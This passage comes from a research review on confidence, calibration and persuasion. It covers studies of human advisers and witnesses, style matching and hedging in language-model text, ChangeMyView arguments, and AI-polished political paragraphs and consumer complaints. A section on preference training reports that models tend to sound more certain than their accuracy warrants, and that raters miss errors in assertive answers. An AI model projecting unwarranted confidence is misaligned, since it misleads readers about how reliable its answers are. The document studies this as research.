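In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking liked the overconfident adviser more, which suggests that confidence is not only a shortcut for people who would rather not think. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found something close to the opposite using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. The two results may be compatible, since people can enjoy thinking and still not question their first answer.

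Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even when their average confidence was lower. Someone who is 90% sure about one football match and 55% sure about another seems to know which match is hard to predict.

Following the more confident person is often a good idea. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) had 56 students work in pairs to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but not show each other the likenesses, and each partner's pay depended on both partners' choices. As predicted, the partner with the better likeness was more confident and tended to persuade the other. The effect was much larger in a second experiment with geometric shapes. In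 a third, it was about as strong over instant messages as face to face, so people don't need a firm voice or a steady gaze to persuade in this way.

However, Pulford and colleagues randomised the strength of the evidence, not the tone. Partners with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and this may have persuaded the others. The partners also shared a goal, and the researchers doubt that a used-car dealer's confidence would have the same effect on a customer.

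In three consumer experiments by Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, and experts were more persuasive when they admitted some doubt. Tormala's explanation, in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010), was that a mismatch between expertise and certainty makes a message more intriguing. But Løhre and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2024 with 1,018 people and found no sign that the effect of certainty reversed with expertise. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, a database entry on replications of the 2010 paper, reports an effect of certainty that is, if anything, larger for experts (0.28 standard deviations) than for non-experts (0.10, small enough to be chance).

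### Witnesses whose mistakes come to light

Courtroom testimony suits the study of calibration because a lawyer can expose a witness's mistake in front of the jury. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, by Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments that use this setting. Jarrett (2007) describes their designs in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half of the versions he was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief left the victim's room. The students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one if the testimony had no mistake, but less credible if it did.

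The students also gave verdicts, which are closer to persuasion than credibility ratings are. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake. But with only about a dozen students per version, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the two.

In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

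In a follow-up, MacCoun and colleagues concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers had good reason to believe what they said. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports an online replication with 108 people. Two witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault in an accident but named the same man as a passenger. One was confident about everything, and the other was unsure only about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose account they believed. They then learned that both witnesses had named the wrong man, and later that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver.

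A separate group of 109 people read the same testimony but learned that both witnesses had named the right man. They then learned that the man's back had been turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Credibility of the confident witness | Credibility of the hesitant witness | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
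| Both named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Second group: testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The drop in the first group is strikingly large, given that the mistake had no bearing on who caused the accident. The confident witness was wrong about a passenger, and most people stopped believing his whole account. The hesitant witness made the same mistake and, if anything, gained credibility. In the second group, the confident witness lost more than a point even though everything he said about the passenger was true. People evidently cared whether his confidence was justified, and treated the mistake mainly as a sign that it wasn't.

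But these experiments make calibration easy to judge. The researchers announced the mistake, set the two witnesses side by side and asked the same questions three times, which encourages people to change their answers. A reader in ordinary life has to discover the mistake herself and remember how sure the writer had sounded. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which one witness was confident about a true statement and a false one, while another was confident only about the true one. Adults later put more faith in the second witness, but partly distracted adults trusted the first, as did five- and six-year-olds.

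### Advisers with and without a known record

Sah and colleagues set out to explain why overconfidence helped Price and Stone's financial adviser but hurt the witnesses. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets. After each guess, an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture suggested a ten-pound range, and the participant could revise the guess. The researchers measured persuasion as the fraction of the gap between the first guess and the advice that the participant closed. Someone who first says 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 scores 0.7, having moved 14 of the 20 pounds.

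For the first five photographs, the adviser was either about 95% or about 30% sure, and either always right or always wrong. Participants saw the true weight after each one. High confidence raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23, much as in the witness experiments.

Accurate advisers persuaded people more, moving them 0.84 of the way compared with 0.54 for inaccurate ones, but confidence had no clear effect on persuasion in either group. The confident adviser who was always wrong therefore damaged his reputation but did not clearly lose influence. Much of the case for calibration rests on credibility ratings, and this result is a reason to be careful about treating them as measures of persuasion.

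In a second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, the researchers varied what participants could find out about the adviser's accuracy. When participants got this information free, the results were similar to those of the first experiment. When they got none, confident advisers moved them 0.93 of the way towards the advice and hesitant ones 0.60, and accuracy made no difference because participants could not detect it. These participants rated a confident adviser with an unknown record well below one known to be accurate (3.54 against 4.41), but they followed the advice about as closely.

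The remaining participants could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could win at most two tickets on each. They bought it only 22% of the time. Confident advisers again persuaded them more (0.77 against 0.54). Confidence also discouraged checking, as people with a confident adviser bought the information an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant one. The hypothetical listener who follows Bayes' rule was equally likely to discover an error however confident the adviser sounded. If real people check confident statements less than half as often, an overconfident adviser is less likely to be caught than that calculation implied.

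Among participants who never bought any information, the figures were 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones, while those who bought some showed no gap. This is consistent with the idea that checking protects people from unfounded confidence, but participants chose whether to check, and those who did may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

Feedback matters so much because it lets people judge an adviser by her track record instead of her tone. How quickly they stop relying on tone depends on how plainly the record contradicts it. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, the contradiction was extreme. A calibrated adviser who is 95% sure each time has about a three in ten million chance of being wrong five times in a row. If she is only 30% sure, the chance is about one in six, so the same five errors are very weak evidence against her.

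Price and Stone's students also got feedback, but it made overconfidence much harder to notice. If the calibrated adviser's confidence averaged about 75%, to match a record of 18 out of 24, the overconfident one's averaged about 90%, and he should have been right about 21 or 22 stocks. To notice the shortfall, a student would have had to keep track of both his hits and his stated probabilities. Sah and colleagues add that the students had made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had little reason to do so. Feedback favours calibration only if people can easily use it to judge the speaker.

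Many of the subjects on which people try to persuade each other offer hardly any feedback. Sah and colleagues point out that political candidates' predictions are often too vague or too distant to check, and that matters of opinion rarely have a clear right answer. The woman who asked about parking charges could learn a stranger's weight in seconds, but she would need months to find out whether the shops on her street had sold more, and even then she might not know whether the charges were the reason.

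## Text analysis of what models write and of arguments that changed minds

Experiments on human advisers can show that a confident tone persuades, but they cannot show whether language models write in one. Researchers study that by counting features in text that models have produced. They have also counted features in arguments between people to see which are more common when somebody changes their mind.

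### Few mistakes, but not always easy reading

By 2023, language models made very few spelling and grammar mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models, and noticed such mistakes in fewer than 1% of the 900 texts.

Text without mistakes can still be hard to read, and the evidence is mixed on whether models' arguments are harder to read than people's. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites a study by Carrasco-Farre in which models' arguments were more complex and less readable than people's. A 2023 study by Palmer and Spirling found that models' arguments were simpler. If processing fluency matters, correct spelling may make models more persuasive, while long sentences may sometimes make them less so.

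Model text also differs from human text in ways that have little to do with errors, style matching or confidence. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), models appeal to logic more often than people do and express support and trust less often. If one kind of text is more persuasive than the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Do models adapt to their users?

Whether language models appear to adapt to their users' style depends on how researchers measure adaptation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) gave sixteen models the opening turns of a conversation between two people and had them write one speaker's remaining turns. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written by learners of English. For each turn, the researchers compared the model's reply with the reply in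 the original conversation and with a random line from the same collection.

Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature. In 44 of them, models matched the previous speaker's function words better than random lines did. In 30 of the 48 comparisons for length and 38 for reusing the other speaker's words, models matched the previous speaker significantly more closely than the original speakers did. For function words, they did so in 5 to 27 comparisons, depending on the category.

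However, the human standard was sometimes low. In the film scripts, the original replies matched better than random lines did on only one of nine categories of function word, probably because a screenwriter had invented both sides of the conversation. Models tuned to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use, generally matched less closely than models that had only learned to predict text, although the tuned models repeated names more often. Larger models matched slightly less closely than smaller ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

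In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real chats between ChatGPT and its users. Each side gets a separate score, which is the chance that its reply contains a type of word when the previous message did, minus the chance that any of its replies contains it. For example, if a chatbot uses a negation such as "not" in 60% of all its replies, but in 75% of its replies to messages that contain one, its score for negations is 0.15. Because the score compares each writer with their own habits, it is closer to a measure of accommodation than a simple similarity score is.

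The table gives the scores for English. The middle column shows what happens to the average for function words when negations are left out.

| Writer | Function words | Function words without negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.442 |
| ChatGPT's users | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.104 |

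ChatGPT adapted to its users about twice as much as they did to it on function words, and three times as much on nouns. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users did in the seven other languages that Blevins examined, and its adaptation did not steadily grow or shrink over a conversation.

But a large part of ChatGPT's lead on function words comes from negations. Without them, its average is only a little above that of people in everyday dialogues. The noun scores partly reflect subject matter, since a reply to a question about parking will probably contain the word "parking" in any style. Subject matter could affect the function-word scores too, because a user who pastes in code tends to get code back, and code contains few articles or pronouns. The chats involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

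Durandard and colleagues used the same collection of chats and concluded that models match their users' style poorly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 0.68 on the standard style-matching score, far below the 0.83 to 0.94 that is usual for conversations. In a second collection of chats, the models' averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Scores fell slightly between the first exchange and the second, then stayed level.

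These findings are compatible because the two measures track different things. The standard score compares how two parties write overall, and a user who types short commands writes very differently from a chatbot that answers in paragraphs. Blevins's measure only tracks whether the chatbot departs from its own habits. A chatbot could use more negations than usual after the woman from the parking example writes "not", even if its writing is still very different from hers overall.

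*AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) examined replies to 13,498 posts on social and political subjects from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change it. For each post, the study compared the most and least popular human replies with replies by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. On hundreds of measures of language and argument quality, the models' replies followed the original post more closely than the human replies did. A simple classifier could still tell model replies from human ones with over 98% accuracy. The models used a less varied vocabulary, expressed more explicit respect and asked for justification less often.

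The match may be closer partly because the models saw only the post. Human commenters could also read each other's replies, and they referred to other participants more often.

### Hedges that carry little information

To express confidence well, a model has to use words like "probably" to mean roughly the same probabilities as its readers do, and choose among those words according to how likely it is to be right. Recent models seem better at matching readers' understanding of the words than at choosing words that fit their chance of being right.

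Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models convert eleven expressions of probability into percentages. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. A model that writes "possible" for an even chance may therefore sound less sure than it should. However, the human average combines some people who take "possible" to mean almost no chance with others who take it to mean about fifty-fifty.

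Choosing the right phrase is harder, even when the model knows the probability. In Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, nine models received simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood, and picked one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually picked the same phrase when they got the same prediction again. But the phrases did not reliably get stronger as the probabilities rose, and the models did worse still at describing how certain each prediction was. Stating the key figures in the prompt did not solve the problem. (The calibration score also penalised models for leaving some phrases unused, so it measures more than wrong choices.)

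A model might use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer each question several times and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of its other answers that did not contradict that sentence. They then calculated the average confidence for each hedge.

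Within one set of questions, these averages predicted confidence in new sentences fairly well, with a typical error for GPT-5 of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied averages from one set to another, that error rose to 0.26. Most models appeared to rank hedges in a similar order across sets, but partly because unhedged sentences ranked as the most confident. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

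Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether a model's hedges predict whether its answer is right. They gave each of 115 expressions the probability that people attach to it and used these values as the predictions. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Smaller models used a narrower range of expressions than larger ones.

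These researchers asked the models to express uncertainty or gave them phrases to choose from, so the results are weak evidence of how often models hedge by default. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier findings that models hedge little because they favour decisive answers. In one 2023 study, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

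Models can also hedge without conveying any particular doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by models with 150 by people. A hedge such as "some studies suggest" indicates how strong the evidence is, whereas "performed" hesitancy sounds like doubt but isn't tied to any evidence. Performed hesitancy was about twice as common in the models' texts, though some of it may be due to the prompt, which told the models to take a clear position and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The models also used nearly twice as many groups of three parallel phrases as human experts did.

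Instructions affect the persuasive tone of models' writing in general. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) found that automatic detectors recognised persuasion more easily in models' freely written text than in human text, perhaps because the models overdid it. Detection became much harder when the models were told to be subtle.

### Why training may reward an assured tone

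Preference training could help explain why language models sound confident by default. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, a model trained on their choices will learn to sound sure, even if it is no more likely to be right.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters behave this way. They gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated each answer's quality, marked its errors and rated its assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, although this may be partly because people perceive good answers as more assertive.

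The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for factual errors. Crowdworkers missed some of the errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, when they actually contained fewer. The researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

If these raters are typical, preference training should be better at removing visible errors than hidden ones, because raters can only mark down the mistakes they notice. Even the mistakes they notice may have little effect on ratings. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered an answer's overall rating far less than a refusal to answer did.

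The evidence that training changes tone is weaker. Llama 2, which had gone through extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model when their answers were of similar quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models also differed in other ways. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a theoretical argument that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and that models therefore learn to make confident assertions, but it adds no measurements.

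Training may not strengthen all three features. Blevins and colleagues found that the tuned models in their comparison generally matched the other speaker's style less closely. Tuning usually includes preference training, so the process that makes a chatbot sound surer may also make it sound less like its user. The comparison can't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

### Which replies change minds on ChangeMyView

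Raters' preferences show what people like, which may not be what persuades them. ChangeMyView offers more direct evidence, because posters award a delta to replies that changed their view. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015, before language models could have written the replies. They paired each successful line of argument with the unsuccessful one on the same post whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. This let them focus on how people argued more than on what they said.

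The best predictor of a reply's success was using different content words from the original post. A statistical model based only on the overlap in words between reply and post picked the winning reply in 65% of new pairs, compared with 60% for one based on the reply's own words. Winning replies were also longer and calmer, and contained more links.

Winning replies shared more of the post's small, common words than losing replies did, and they also used more hedges. But longer replies contain more of almost everything. When Tan and colleagues shortened the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the other, winners shared fewer of these words than losers, and the difference in hedges was no longer significant. Shortening a reply can remove the part that persuaded, so these results don't rule out an effect of style matching or hedging, but they provide only weak support for either.

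The researchers did not count spelling mistakes. In the example pair they print, about whether drivers should choose their own speed, the winning reply has more mistakes than the losing one, including "there own speed". One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a reply with a few visible errors can still persuade a reader who wants to hear the argument.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used the same data but kept only posts where at least one direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each such reply with a random unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. They also had eight models play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

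The table shows how strongly each feature of a reply was associated with success, after adjusting for the other measured features. An odds ratio above 1 means that success was more likely when the feature was higher. A ratio of 1.07 raises a 50% chance of success to about 52%, and a ratio of 1.46 raises it to about 59%.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
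| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content words that differ from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (just misses significance) | 1.05 |

Assertive language was therefore only weakly associated with changed minds. The word list is also a rough measure of confidence, because it includes words like "nothing" and "anyone", which may simply appear in sweeping claims. Other lists have similar problems. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out negated boosters such as "not clearly", but it counts "may" as a hedge even in "you may park here". Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the assertive replies were right, so their result does not show whether calibrated confidence persuades people.

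The larger associations, for length, links and new content, fit the rival explanation at least as well as they fit the three features, because a long reply with links and unfamiliar points probably contains more factual claims, although nobody counted them. These associations also suggest that a reply is less likely to succeed if it repeats the poster's subject matter. A writer can copy someone's style while telling them something new, so this doesn't count against style matching.

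Models were poor judges of what had persuaded people. Their decisions disagreed with the real posters' in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The clearest difference was that replies with new content were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Chen and colleagues also report that models favoured formatting more than people did, but the two odds ratios are almost identical. The result for models pooled decisions from eight models, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

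This could matter for preference training, where a model sometimes replaces human raters. If that model gives higher ratings to replies that stay close to the user's words, chatbots trained on those ratings may echo users more than people find convincing. However, the eight models were playing a role and might respond differently when rating replies.

### Skilled writers and other confounders

Comparing two replies to the same post controls for the poster and the subject, but not for who wrote each reply. Someone who knows traffic law will probably write more about speed limits, link to sources, raise points the poster had missed and sound sure of them. These features would then correlate with success even if only the writer's knowledge persuaded anyone. Chen and colleagues adjust for the features they measured, but this does not solve the problem because they did not measure knowledge of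 the subject.

Some writers do seem to be better at changing minds than others. In Tan and colleagues' data, people who had tried to change more views had a higher success rate, but frequent contributors' success rate did not rise over time. They may have been better at arguing from the start, or they may have improved but moved on to harder cases.

In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two people to reply were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. People who reply early may also be more confident or better informed, so part of the advantage of an assertive reply could come from being early.

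The delta is a crude measure. It treats a small concession the same as a complete change of mind, and a reply that Chen and colleagues counted as unsuccessful may have persuaded the poster after further discussion. The posters had also asked strangers to argue with them, unlike the woman who complained about parking charges, who might be less patient with a long reply full of links.

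## Experiments on spelling, coherence and polish

A well-written reply on ChangeMyView may persuade people because its writer knows the subject rather than because of the writing. Experiments that randomly assign people to read texts of different quality better isolate the effect of the writing.

### Twenty-four models and the basics of writing

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 test of whether larger language models write more persuasive messages. The 24 models each wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. Of the 25,982 American adults who took part, about three quarters read one of these 720 messages, a few read a message by a person and the rest read nothing. All then rated their agreement with the position from 0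 to 100.

The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret and which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion. These models are now outdated, but they are useful here because some of them often failed to write a coherent message on the right subject. Current models rarely fail at this, so repeating the test with them would show little about how such failures affect persuasiveness.

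A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points, and larger models persuaded more. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count went with 1.26 more points of persuasion. For a model ten times as large, that comes to

1.26 × ln(10) = 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 points

with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 4.3.

The gain does not seem to have continued at that rate among the larger models. If it had, a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by about 4.7 points, but Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, found that a flattening curve fitted the data somewhat better. If that curve is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters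 would beat the largest models in the study by less than one point.

To find out why larger models persuaded more, the researchers scored every message from 0 to 3 for task completion, with one point each for mostly correct language, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4's scores matched theirs on 96% of the individual judgements, so the researchers used it to score the full set.

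Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on task completion had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, while those that scored between 2.5 and 3 were clearly persuasive. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Message length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language were not significant predictors.

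Part of this result is true almost by definition. A fluent message that argues for the wrong side scores 2, and nobody would expect it to move readers towards the position it attacks. A fluent essay on another subject scores 1. The result therefore shows that a message must make the intended argument to persuade anyone of it, but it is very little evidence about the effect of spelling, since a message with a few typos can still get full marks.

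Other weaknesses are that the researchers chose the analysis after planning the study, rather than preregistering it, and did not randomise the scores. In the 2024 version, they concluded that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models. In the published version, they were more cautious, saying that the score might only accompany another, unmeasured cause.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also had perfect task completion scores, so task completion can't explain why one current model persuades more than another, or show whether writing that is better than competent persuades more. Something besides size clearly mattered, because messages varied a good deal in persuasiveness even after the researchers adjusted for the model's size and the issue. The standard deviation was 3.4 points between messages and 1.0 between models. Some of that variation may come from small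 models that wrote one coherent message and one incoherent one.

### What AI help changes in a political argument

Ordinary people's writing varies much more than current models' writing, so comparing the two is one way to see what polish adds. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement, listed at least two reasons and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second paragraph from the rating, the list of reasons or the writer's full paragraph. Writers could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases.

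Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities, without knowing that a model had written any of them. AI help changed the ratings on all 29. On scales from 0 to 100, it made the paragraphs seem more informative (+23.4), clearer (+9.5) and more relevant (+8.7). It made their writers seem more confident (+7.8) and more extreme in their opinions (+4.5). Readers also thought the writers were better educated and more likely to be native speakers of English.

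The changes were largest for people whose own writing made the weakest impression. Writers who had seemed less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who had seemed more confident than 90% gained 2.6.

The changes also depended on how much information the model had. Readers' impressions, averaged over 20 qualities rated from 0 to 100, changed by about 10 points when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, by 6.0 points when it was told to improve the full paragraph, and by 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. Polishing someone's existing words therefore seems to produce about half of the change, though a model might also add new arguments when it has a full paragraph.

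Röttger and colleagues then tested whether these impressions matter. In a trust game, 802 new readers decided how much of 20 pence to give to the author of a paragraph. They were told that the author would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. In a separate persuasion study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each reader did this for four proposals. For a fifth, they read an irrelevant text as a control, such as one about lighthouses.

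Both studies used 400 pairs of paragraphs, each with one written by a person and one written by a model from that person's list of reasons. The researchers picked the 200 pairs in which the model had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least. The table shows how much better the model's paragraphs did than the human ones.

| Pairs of paragraphs | Extra money entrusted to the writer | Extra shift in readers' opinions |
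|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.56 pence | 1.41 points |
| Impressions changed least | 0.58 pence | No significant difference |
| Impressions changed most | 2.49 pence | 2.87 points |

AI help therefore persuaded people only where it noticeably changed how the text came across. One would expect this whether the persuasion came from polish, information or confidence. The models wrote from short lists of reasons, so they could add arguments and facts that the person had not mentioned. Informativeness changed more than any other rating the researchers report from the 0–100 scales, so the pairs with the largest overall change probably include many in which the model's text contained more information than the person's.

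Confidence is just as hard to separate from polish. In another of the studies, Röttger and colleagues had models write several versions of a paragraph and used the one that seemed least likely to exaggerate the writer's position. The exaggeration fell by more than half, but the models' effects on apparent confidence and on clarity also shrank by about 27% each, although nobody had tried to reduce them. Readers who find a paragraph clear also tend to find its writer confident and firm in their views, so changing one impression usually changes the others.

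The researchers also selected the pairs by their ratings instead of creating the differences at random. Since AI help changed impressions most where the human writing was weakest, many of the "changed most" pairs probably contain an unusually poor human paragraph. The 2.87 points may therefore be due as much to how unpersuasive those paragraphs were as to how well the models wrote. A cleaner test would measure opinion change from full paragraphs whose language a model had corrected without changing the arguments. Röttger and colleagues collected ratings for improved full paragraphs, but their persuasion study did not include those paragraphs.

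### Complaints rewritten with the same facts

Research on consumer complaints comes closer to holding the facts constant. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency that forwards them to the firm concerned. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a commercial AI detector classed almost none of the complaints as probably written by a model. By March 2024 the share had risen to 9.8%. Firms offered money or some other remedy in response to 49.3% of the complaints classed as probably written by a model, compared with 39.9% of those that seemed entirely human.

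People who use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, for example in how strong their cases are. To correct for this, the researchers used two instrumental variables, which should affect whether people use a model but have no other effect on whether they get a remedy. These were how many households in each person's area had Internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. After this correction, using a model raised the chance of a remedy by an estimated 6.9 percentage points. Neither variable had predicted remedies before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption that they have no other effect but does not prove it.

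The estimate also suggested that people with a poorer chance of success were more likely to use a model. Shin and colleagues therefore describe models as an equaliser. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI help did most for writers who had made a weak impression on their own.

Shin and colleagues attribute the 6.9 points to presentation because the effect remained when they controlled for a numerical summary of each complaint's meaning. But such a summary could easily miss an added date or a reference to the right law. *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024), an earlier version of the research, also raises the possibility that when a complaint reads as if a lawyer wrote it, the firm might respond better to avoid legal trouble, without being persuaded that the complaint is justified.

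The experiments avoid some of these problems. The researchers took real complaints and had ChatGPT edit them to be clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the content the same. Participants imagined they handled complaints for a financial firm and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Nobody saw two versions of the same complaint. The table shows how much higher people rated the edited complaints than the originals.

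| Experiment | Participants | What was different about it | Gain from editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Kim, first | 210 graduates | Participants also rated the writing | 0.74 |
| Shin and Kim, second | 400 people with experience in finance | Participants had to judge mainly by clarity or by professionalism | 0.90 to 1.17 |
| Shin and colleagues, first | 301 people | Participants rated only compensation | 0.31 |
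| Shin and colleagues, second | 303 graduates with experience in finance | Same complaints as in the first | 0.32 |
| Shin and colleagues, third | 406 people with experience in finance | New complaints, edited only for clarity, with no increase in length | 0.17 |

(The range for Shin and Kim's second experiment covers complaints that ChatGPT had edited for some quality other than the one participants were judging by.)

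For comparison, complaints that had won money in real life scored 0.53 points higher in a pilot study than complaints that had not. A gain of 0.31 is more than half of that difference, and a gain of 0.17 is about a third of it. Shin and Kim's larger gains may have come from drawing attention to the writing, since a person who has just rated a complaint's clarity is likely to give clarity more weight.

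The third experiment by Shin and colleagues is the best test of polish because the edited complaints were not significantly longer than the originals. The gain was smaller than in the earlier experiments, and length may explain part of the difference. But the margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.31, so the result is compatible with the gain of only 0.26 that edits for clarity produced in the first experiment.

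Shin and Kim use "linguistic feature alignment" to mean improving many qualities of a text at once, so that different readers each find something they value. They present it as a branch of style matching, but in their account the model doesn't copy anyone's style or need to know anything about the reader. Suppose one complaint handler cares most about clarity and another about a professional tone. A customer who tries hard to sound professional may fill the complaint with jargon and annoy the handler who wants clarity. When ChatGPT edits the complaint to be more professional, it also makes it clearer, so the result suits both handlers.

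Shin and Kim's second experiment tested this idea by telling half the participants to judge mainly by clarity and the other half mainly by professionalism. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited for a quality other than the one participants were told to judge by still did better than the originals. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if everyone preferred good writing. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed complaints that were clearer without being more professional. However, each kind of edit improved clarity, coherence and professionalism together. In their discussion, Shin and Kim also suggest a narrower explanation, that polish helps in a formal complaint but might do harm in a casual setting such as online dating, where it could make the writer seem less human.

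Shin and colleagues attribute the gains to the peripheral route to persuasion, in which readers rely on cues, but their results don't establish this. Clear writing also makes it easier to see what the firm did wrong and what it owes the customer, which would help readers who weigh the arguments carefully. As with typos, varying the strength of the case could separate the two explanations, since easier understanding should help strong complaints more than weak ones.

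### Typos in a chatbot's messages

Inserting a typo changes almost nothing else in a text, so its effect is easier to isolate than that of a rewrite, which changes many things at once. Researchers can also use typos to test the opposite prediction, that small flaws help a chatbot by making it seem human.

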